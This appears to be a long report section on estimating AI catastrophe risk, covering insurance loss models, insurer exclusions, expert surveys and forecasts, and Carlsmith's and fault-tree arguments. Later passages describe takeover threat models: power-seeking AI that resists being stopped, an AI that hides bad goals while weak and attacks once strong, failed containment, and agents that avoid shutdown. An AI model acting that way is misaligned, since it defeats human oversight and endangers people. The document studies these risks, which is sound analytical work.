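### Dark Speculation

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate AI losses that have no precedent. Lead author Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist and is not part of the broker Guy Carpenter. Carpenter and his colleagues argue that analysts of AI risk can't list everything that might go wrong, let alone assign probabilities to it. Those who rely on past events will tend to treat the worst loss so far as the worst possible.

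The proposal builds on an exercise that the US Treasury already runs for terrorism insurance. In its 2024 request for data, the Treasury described a car bomb that explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta and spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. Insurers had to estimate the losses they would face from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

For AI, one organisation would write a similarly detailed scenario. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 subway passengers to it. A separate group of underwriters, who price insurance, would estimate the scenario's probability and cost. The organisation would add the result to its running total, publish it and write another.

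The loss model behind this is a compound Poisson process, a standard tool in insurance. It draws a random number of events for the year, N, and a random loss for each of them, then adds up the losses:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Suppose serious AI failures occur on average once every five years. Nine in ten cost $10 billion and one in ten costs $200 billion. Each year then has an 82% chance of no failure, a 16% chance of one and a 2% chance of two or more. One simulated year might have no failures, another might have a single $10 billion failure, and a third might have one failure of each size, for a total loss of $210 billion.

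The average annual loss is the yearly rate of events multiplied by the average loss per event. The average failure costs (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 200) = $29 billion, so the average annual loss is 0.2 × 29 = $5.8 billion. The $200 billion failures account for $4 billion of that, although they happen only once in 50 years on average.

An analyst who knew only about the $10 billion failures would estimate the annual loss at $1.8 billion, less than a third of the true figure. Carpenter and colleagues allow that she might think of some of the missing scenarios. If those accounted for a quarter of the missing $4 billion, her estimate would rise to $2.8 billion. They conclude that analysts who don't speculate systematically will underestimate the risk.

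That conclusion depends on the underwriters being roughly right, and they have no real catastrophe to check their answers against. In the example, nobody could tell from experience whether a $200 billion failure happens once in 50 years or once in 500. At once in 500 years, it would contribute $0.4 billion a year instead of $4 billion. The paper's basic treatment assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, but writing more stories won't correct an error they all make.

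The terrorism exercise is of limited help for AI because the Treasury mainly asks insurers how much an attack would cost, and the frequency of AI losses is at least as hard to estimate as their cost. Frequency is harder to estimate when a scenario is detailed. The chance of a bomb on that corner of Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a given Tuesday is practically zero, so underwriters have to decide which wider class of attacks the scenario represents. If two scenarios represent overlapping classes, adding them together counts some of the risk twice.

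Carpenter and colleagues recognise other limits. People will fail to imagine some events, however many stories they write. The simple model treats events as independent, but one newly discovered weakness could lead to a series of attacks. An AI system with harmful goals might choose actions that nobody has written about, because people would be less prepared for them. Some scenarios could also frighten the underwriters into estimates that are far too high, although Carpenter and colleagues argue that keeping the underwriters separate from the writers should help them stay sceptical.

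The model also needs a finite average loss. It can handle a failed power grid, but human extinction has no agreed price, and assigning it an enormous one makes the total depend almost entirely on that choice. Carpenter and colleagues don't estimate AI losses themselves. Their method is a sensible way to organise guesses and find missing scenarios, and it may show where a safeguard could interrupt the chain of events, but it doesn't supply the missing frequencies.

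### Exclusions and new cover

Insurers have so far paid few large claims for AI. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* says AI-related cyber claims remain limited. S&P Global reported in July 2026 that insurers had not yet seen many of the mass claims they feared from AI-assisted hacking. They were nevertheless on guard because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities.

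Some insurers had already begun to limit their exposure. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. AIG said it then had no plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which also drafts standard policy wordings, prepared generative AI exclusions that American liability insurers could use from January 2026.

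Other insurers sell cover for AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's began to offer cover, developed by Armilla, for legal claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Insurance Business' *Cyber re/insurance market hits new high as AI risks reshape coverage* reports a Munich Re survey in which 63% of executives wanted to buy insurance against AI risks.

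There is still no established estimate of insurers' total possible losses from AI comparable to Guy Carpenter's figures for cyber. Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so an insurer may not know how much AI risk it has already accepted.

Insurers may be excluding AI only because the losses could arrive together, even if they don't expect huge losses on average. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, there will be more than 20 of them less than once in 500 years, so the insurer can manage with modest reserves. If all 1,000 customers use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the expected loss is still $10 million, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer owes $1 billion, so it might well refuse to cover them.

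An insurer might also refuse to cover a risk because it can't tell whether the chance of a loss is 0.1% or 5%. A premium high enough for a 5% chance will drive away customers who think the chance is 0.1%, and a lower premium could ruin the insurer if the chance is in fact 5%.

Past exclusions are mixed evidence on whether the risks that insurers exclude cause large losses. Standard American home insurance excludes floods, which cause large and frequent losses. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers excluded terrorism until Congress passed a law in 2002 that required them to offer cover, with government support. In the following two decades, the Treasury certified no attacks under that law. NotPetya led to years of argument over war exclusions, and Lloyd's warned in 2023 that its revised wording could reduce its profits, according to The Record, which suggests that insurers don't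 exclude only the cover that loses money on average.

The fall in cyber insurance prices is an equally ambiguous sign of how worried insurers are. Howden Re says prices are in their fourth consecutive year of decline, but attributes this largely to insurers having more capacity than customers want to buy. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* warns that competition could push prices below what the risk justifies. Insurers' decisions about prices and exclusions are therefore weak evidence about the expected loss from AI.

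## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Underwriters who price an unprecedented AI failure have to guess how often it will happen. Some researchers put such questions to specialists, a practice called expert elicitation. Their surveys cover advanced AI, which insurers' models mostly leave out, and in some surveys the same people answer questions about both AI and other causes of catastrophe.

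### A panel of 272 AI specialists

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI specialists from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, people answer the same questions several times without knowing who else is on the panel, and between rounds they see what the others answered and why. This removes disagreements that come from misunderstanding the question and leaves the real ones.

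The panel considered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk in their field, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once for a "business as usual" future, in which nobody takes new precautions against AI risks, and once for a future with cost-effective precautions. The table gives the panel's average chance of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

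| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Even with precautions, all 24 had at least a 5% chance.

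Past disasters suggest about a 69% chance of a natural event that costs more than $100 billion in any five years, and about a 5% chance of one that kills more than a million people. The panel's highest figure for AI lies between the two, so they consider even the worst AI risk much less likely than a comparable natural disaster if they were thinking of money, but about four times as likely if they were thinking of deaths. We can't tell which they had in mind, because each answer covers every kind of harm at once. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists may have focused on the harm that was easiest to quantify. They also accept that the thresholds may not be equally bad, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be as bad as 100 million deaths rather than one million.

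The figures for separate risks don't give a total for AI either. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance that at least one of the 24 would become catastrophic, and they warn that such outcomes are probably correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If the same few events would cause all the catastrophes, it might be little more than 21.5%. The risks certainly overlap, because a bioweapon made with AI's help could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

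Another problem is that the 69% refers to single events, while several of the AI risks, such as unemployment, would do their damage gradually. Natural disasters cause about $1.3 trillion in losses in an average five-year period, so their combined damage is practically certain to exceed $100 billion.

The financial scale also has a gap between the catastrophic level and the one below it. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because estimates suggested that some harms already exceeded that amount every year. They left the next level down at $100 million to $10 billion, so a panellist who expected a $50 billion loss had to choose between two levels that didn't fit. The most expensive device failures so far, which cost somewhere between $10 billion and $20 billion, also fall in this gap.

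### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a more direct comparison because its organisers asked about AI and natural hazards in the same terms. The 169 participants included experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. From June to October, they made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

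*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes together. The table adds the medians for AI.

| Chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe, AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction, AI | 0.4% | 3% |

For natural hazards other than disease, such as asteroids and eruptions, the superforecasters' medians were 0.05% for a catastrophe and roughly 0.004% for extinction. The domain experts' medians were of the same order of magnitude. The superforecasters thought AI was about 40 times as likely as these hazards to cause a catastrophe, and about 100 times as likely to cause extinction. The domain experts saw an even wider gap.

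Counting disease as a natural disaster narrows the gap between AI and nature. The superforecasters gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, so they considered AI only about twice as likely as nature to cause one. Natural pandemics have about as good a claim to be called natural disasters as volcanic eruptions do, although reinsurers leave pandemics out of their natural disaster figures and Ord counts them separately.

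Geological evidence provides a partial check on the forecast for natural hazards. The chance of a super-eruption by 2100 is about 0.5%. If super-eruptions were the only such hazard, a 0.05% chance of catastrophe would mean that about one in ten of them kills a tenth of humanity. That fraction is a guess, but the estimated frequency of super-eruptions comes from ash deposits. The AI forecasts have no comparable physical evidence at any step, which helps explain why the two groups' medians for an AI catastrophe differ almost sixfold.

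### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public several times a year. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey of May and June 2026, which kept the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of 10% of humanity within five years. The median forecasts of an AI catastrophe that assume no particular speed of AI progress come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

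| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 is ten times what it was in 2022, although the time remaining has shrunk by nearly half. Their estimate for 2100 has barely changed. The experts' figures look lower than in 2022, but the two panels had different members, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

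In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk in each person's forecast. The median share among experts was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. The rest of the risk includes nuclear war and pandemics as well as earthquakes and eruptions.

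These shares depend on what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated the other dangers as largely separate from AI. One participant thought a disaster of this size would probably involve human decisions, with AI as a secondary factor.

The institute also asked how likely a single AI-driven event is to cause "the deaths of at least 50 people or $100 billion in damages" by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters therefore seem to expect serious AI accidents, but ones that kill far fewer than a tenth of humanity. Forecasters most often had in mind errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, which are close to what Gangu feared.

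Fifty deaths is a low threshold, which natural disasters pass many times a year. The Delphi panel's threshold of one million is 20,000 times higher. Yet the experts' answers imply only about a 16% chance of a fifty-death event by 2031, since they gave it a one-in-four chance of happening by then if it happens at all. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone. Some of this difference may come from gradual and intangible harms, which only the Delphi study counted. The rest suggests that the Delphi panel was considerably more pessimistic.

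For yearly financial losses, the most useful forecasts concern cybercrime. The median expert expects losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow (14% a year) and $70 billion if it is rapid (22% a year). The $24 billion difference is a rough estimate of what faster AI progress would add, which can't be calculated from the FBI's count of AI-related complaints. With rapid progress, the experts give a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more. That is about a third of what natural disasters cost worldwide in an average year, though the FBI's figure covers only reported and mostly American losses. The experts expect growth far slower than a doubling every year, which would bring the total above $1.3 trillion by 2031.

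### What AI researchers and Ord estimate

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. The main question in the 2023 survey, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was about the probability of AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest survey, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

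The median doubled, but the mean, which rose by about two points, is a better guide to how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% straight to 10%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If slightly fewer had done so, the pooled median would have been below 10%, and perhaps back at 5%.

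The question doesn't set a deadline, so its results can't be compared with a risk per century. It also combines extinction with a loss of power that might kill nobody, and no natural disaster has a comparable outcome.

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at one in ten, and presents this as his own judgement. He starts from what he takes to be a common view among experts, that there is an even chance of AI able to outperform humans at almost every task arriving within the century. His estimate therefore implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives.

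Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe from all causes at one in six. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* calculates that this is 16 times the superforecasters' median for extinction and 2.5 times the domain experts'. Part of the gap arises because an existential catastrophe can leave survivors. But informed individuals differ widely even on extinction alone. Insider.gr reports that the head of a safety research team at the AI developer Anthropic puts the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%, over a much shorter period than Ord's.

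### Rankings of concern

Business surveys by Allianz and the World Economic Forum cannot show which risk is larger, because neither collects estimates of probability or loss. Allianz's 2026 ranking put AI above natural catastrophes, but respondents to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* put extreme weather first over the next ten years and the adverse outcomes of AI fifth. Over the next two years, they put AI thirtieth.

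Concern and estimated severity can differ widely even among specialists. The Delphi panellists also chose the three risks that worried them most. People's overreliance on AI ranked eighth of 24 for concern but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some of the difference arose because panellists rated severity only in their own fields but could choose any risk as a top concern.

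### Who answers

People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend an hour answering questions about it. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 specialists by email or through other participants' nominations, and 163 completed the survey. The other 109 panellists signed up on a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues say such volunteers may be more concerned than experts in general.

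For its latest survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. Nobody knows what the other 90% think. If half of those who replied thought the risk was at least 10%, but only a fifth of those who didn't reply agreed, the true share among everyone invited would be 23%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups compared in the 2023 survey responded at similar rates. This eases concern about bias from differences such as career stage, but it can't rule out a difference in opinion between people who replied and otherwise similar people who didn't.

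The bias could also be in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues the survey draws on.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because of its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics also declined, the results overstate how worried researchers are.

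Self-selection can have a large effect on survey estimates. Before a public event at Harvard University, audience members answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2% in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap largely to who chose to attend, but also to the changed wording, the use of ranges instead of typed numbers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

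### How wording and number format change the answers

AI Impacts asks about the same development in two ways. Respondents to its latest survey gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but the median date for when every occupation would be fully automatable was 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. If the gap comes from the wording of the questions, wording can probably also change estimates of unfamiliar probabilities by a large factor.

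The scenarios offered in a survey can also influence the answers. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objects to an earlier question in which panellists had to choose among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Anyone who expected less progress than in the slow scenario had no suitable answer. The missing option affects how likely panellists appear to think each scenario is. It matters less for the 2026 forecasts of catastrophe under each scenario, because panellists only had to suppose that the scenario happens.

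The format of the answer matters most for small probabilities. Many people who answer in percentages write 1% for anything unlikely, although a one in a million chance is ten thousand times smaller. When the tournament's organisers offered members of the public a scale of tiny odds, with familiar rare events as examples, the median estimates of extinction risk were several orders of magnitude lower than when they asked for a percentage. Either format could mislead, because percentages push people towards numbers that are too high, while a list of lightning strikes and lottery wins may suggest that the right answer is tiny.

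The superforecasters were used to small probabilities, but a few gave extinction a probability of exactly zero. Taken literally, a zero means no evidence could change their minds, which they surely didn't intend.

The choice of average can also change a result severalfold. If 99 people say 0.1% and one says 50%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 0.6%. The Delphi study reports means while the tournament reports medians, and this difference alone makes the Delphi figures look higher.

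### What the forecasters have got right and wrong

Nobody can yet score the tournament's forecasts for 2100, but some of its other questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. Their accuracy on these questions is therefore not a good reason to prefer either group's estimate of AI risk.

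According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both experts and superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on three standard tests (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY).

Forecasters still seem to be making this mistake. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR, which runs the test, added a new Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed. That model's result nearly reached the median forecasts with almost eight months of the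 year left.

By the experts' own reasoning, this means their estimates of catastrophe are probably too low. The median expert gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, but 10% if progress is rapid by 2030, so someone who accepts those figures and then learns that progress is rapid should double her estimate. But the questions resolved so far test how well people predict AI's abilities, and a forecaster could be right about those and quite wrong about how often a capable system kills people.

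### Whether governments should use these probabilities

In the 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past cases, as with car accidents. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics. The third way is personal judgement, which is all that remains for extinction caused by AI because it has no past cases and no such theory. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting numbers as feelings presented with false precision.

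They also reject the argument that a good record on ordinary questions makes a forecaster trustworthy on this one. Scores provide very little evidence of accuracy on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance of happening this year, and another gives each 0.1%. The chance that no disaster happens is 37% if the first is right and 90% if the second is. A year without disasters would therefore favour the second by only about 2.5 to 1, even though their estimates differ tenfold. The evidence would be weaker still for AI, because there are fewer than 100 unrelated AI catastrophes to ask about.

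One reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to state a probability. A government that takes no precautions against AI is acting as though the risk were small, and other people can at least challenge a stated number. Kaplan and Garrick's view of probability as a degree of belief supports this reply, and the essayist Scott Alexander has defended such probabilities on similar grounds. The reply is a good reason to state a probability, but it doesn't make the probability accurate.

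Forecasting researchers have also looked for near-term events that could show who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt with 22 people, in which the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Neither group moved far towards the other, and they expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap. On this point the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor, since the two groups will probably still disagree in 2030.

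Ranking hazards doesn't require exact figures, but these surveys may be too inaccurate even for that. The superforecasters ranked AI above asteroids and eruptions, and their estimate for AI would have to be about 40 times too high to reverse that order. An error that large is possible, because changing the number format moved the public's answers by even more. If natural pandemics are included, an error of about a factor of two would reverse the ranking, and none of these surveys can be trusted to that accuracy.

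Narayanan and Kapoor still favour government measures that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, such as more transparency from AI companies. A cheap measure of that kind may be worth taking whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. The dispute over the estimates matters much more for expensive measures, such as a long halt to AI development, which could be clearly right if the risk is 10% but clearly wrong if it is 0.1%.

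## Arguments that build up a probability of AI catastrophe

Some authors split an AI catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the results. Survey respondents don't have to explain an answer such as 5%, but readers of a step-by-step estimate can see which step they disagree about, look for evidence on it and ask what might prevent it.

Engineers developed this approach for accidents so rare that past cases can't show how likely they are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a reactor catastrophe down into smaller failures and combined their probabilities. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to know the rates. Most of the steps towards an AI catastrophe have never happened, so their probabilities are still guesses, although splitting the catastrophe into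 steps lets readers see each guess.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known argument of this kind is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith worries that, because power helps with almost any goal, a system with the wrong goals might seek it and actively resist anyone who tried to stop it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but offers no such resistance.

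All six premises refer to the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
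| Power-seeking: some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

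The power-seeking premise concerns damage of at least $1 trillion. Carlsmith equates that to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and it is nearly four average years of natural disaster losses by Munich Re's count. Carlsmith's numbers give a 13.5% chance of at least that much damage by 2070. The expected loss is therefore at least $135 billion, or just under $3 billion a year, which is about 1% of annual natural disaster losses. It could be much higher, because $1 trillion is only the minimum. But to match natural disasters, the damage would have to average nearly $100 trillion when it happened, which is close to a year's world output. The argument therefore gives little support to Gangu's claim about losses unless the damage is close to total.

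Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates imply a much higher risk of existential catastrophe from AI than from natural disasters. Ord puts the natural risk at one in 10,000 per century, or about one in 20,000 over the half-century that Carlsmith considers. Carlsmith's original estimate for AI, 5%, is a thousand times higher.

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked others to review his draft and give their own probabilities. Totals in twelve published reviews ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median between 2% and 3.5%. Ten were above Ord's figure for natural risk, and two were below it.

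The reviewers disagreed most about the later steps. Their estimates ranged from 10% to over 99% for possibility, from 0.1% to 95% for alignment difficulty, and from under 1% to 95% for disempowerment. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gave the highest total. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he calls Carlsmith's 5% "much too low".

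### Fault trees

Carlsmith's argument follows one route to disaster. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a disaster and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. An "and" gate means all the events below it must happen, while an "or" gate means any one of them is enough.

The disaster in their tree begins with an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Six conditions, joined by "and", must all hold:

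- such self-improvement is possible;
- somebody builds the first self-improving AI;
- attempts to contain it fail;
- attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it doesn't develop safe goals by itself;
- nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe.

Preventing any one of these prevents the disaster. Lower in the tree, "or" gates show alternative ways to meet a condition. For instance, developers might design the first self-improving AI from scratch or copy a human brain. Copying a brain has its own "and" gate, because it requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the result.

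Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, but an invented tree with two branches shows how the gates affect the total. In branch A, an AI system seeks power, and the three steps have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 25%. In branch B, terrorists use AI to make and release a weapon, and the steps have probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%. Multiplying along each branch gives 5% for A and 3% for B. Either would cause a catastrophe, so if they are independent the total is

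1 − (0.95 × 0.97) ≈ 7.9%

Adding a third route with a 4% chance raises the total to 11.5%. An analyst who studied only branch A would have reported less than half that total, even if every number in that branch were correct.

Sometimes the analyst doesn't know which gate to use. Barrett and Baum aren't sure whether making an AI's goals safe would require success both before it starts improving itself and while it does so, or whether success at either stage would be enough. They mark such places "AND/OR?". Suppose safety work fails 40% of the time at the earlier stage and 50% of the time at the later one, independently. If success at either stage is enough, the goals end up unsafe 20% of the time. If people must succeed at both, the figure is 70%, which is 3.5 times as high.

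A tree can also show where two experts disagree. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses the six conditions to examine a dispute between the AI researchers Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. Bostrom thinks an AI with bad goals might behave well while it is weak and attack once it is strong. Goertzel expects it to reveal its goals before then, because sustained deception is difficult for a system less intelligent than the people watching it. They also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI human values, and about whether it might acquire them on its own.

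These disagreements affect three of the six probabilities. If Goertzel's figure for each of the three were half of Bostrom's, his overall probability would be an eighth of Bostrom's. Moderate differences at several steps can therefore produce a large difference in the result. Baum and colleagues set the other three probabilities to 100% for convenience, so their calculation isn't a forecast of catastrophe.

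### How multiplying can mislead

Multiplying the separate probabilities of each step gives too low a result when the steps tend to go wrong together. Suppose there is an even chance that the world will be careless about AI. In a careless world, each of three steps has an 80% chance of going wrong, and in a careful one each has a 20% chance. Overall, each step has a 50% chance of going wrong, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct probability that all three go wrong is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%. If the first step goes wrong, the world is probably careless, so the chance for the second rises to 68%. If that goes wrong too, the chance for the third rises to 76%.

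Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so his arithmetic already allows for this, but the conditions are hard to imagine. To estimate the probability of disempowerment, he has to picture a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, and he acknowledges that people may not adjust their views enough when they imagine such a world.

Some methods model the connections between events more explicitly. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, suggest that fault trees alone may be too simple for AI, because a catastrophe would involve interacting technical, economic and political events. One alternative they discuss is cross-impact analysis, in which experts judge how events affect one another's likelihood. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, which store a separate probability for each combination of causes.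 A step with three yes-or-no causes needs eight such probabilities, which may be too many for experts who struggle to estimate even one well.

The number of steps can also bias the result. People hesitate to call anything in the distant future more than 90% likely. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, while ten give 35%, so an author can lower the total just by splitting the same scenario into more premises. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, which again came to about 5%, but it isn't an independent check because he chose its numbers to agree with his longer version.

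Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If it needs five things and each has a 90% chance, humanity has only a 59% chance of surviving. In this framing, reluctance to assign probabilities above 90% makes the risk look larger.

Carlsmith's six premises also leave out some routes to catastrophe. For example, a company might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises. He doesn't count catastrophes in which people misuse AI. One reviewer's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

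These arguments can also be biased towards overestimating the risk, because people who are already worried about AI usually choose the premises. Carlsmith says that he and his friends and colleagues are "*heavily* selected" for concern about the subject. He also suspects that detailed visions of the future like his tend to be wrong. A list of steps towards disaster doesn't separately include what might interrupt them, such as the bans, recalls and new laws that could follow a frightening failure. An author who thinks less about these interruptions will set the probabilities of the power-seeking and disempowerment premises too high. Nobody knows whether this bias is larger than the opposite one.

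### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest of the twelve totals, putting alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) explains why he finds the main arguments unconvincing but gives no probability of his own.

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would therefore pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that they would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

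Thorstad accepts that training can give AI systems the wrong goals. A system rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in view learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. But many such examples come from very simple systems, and language models understand human values much better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

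He also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified case, an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign four different rewards to the four states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the orderings, so most possible goals favour staying on. Turner and colleagues conjectured from results like this that capable agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

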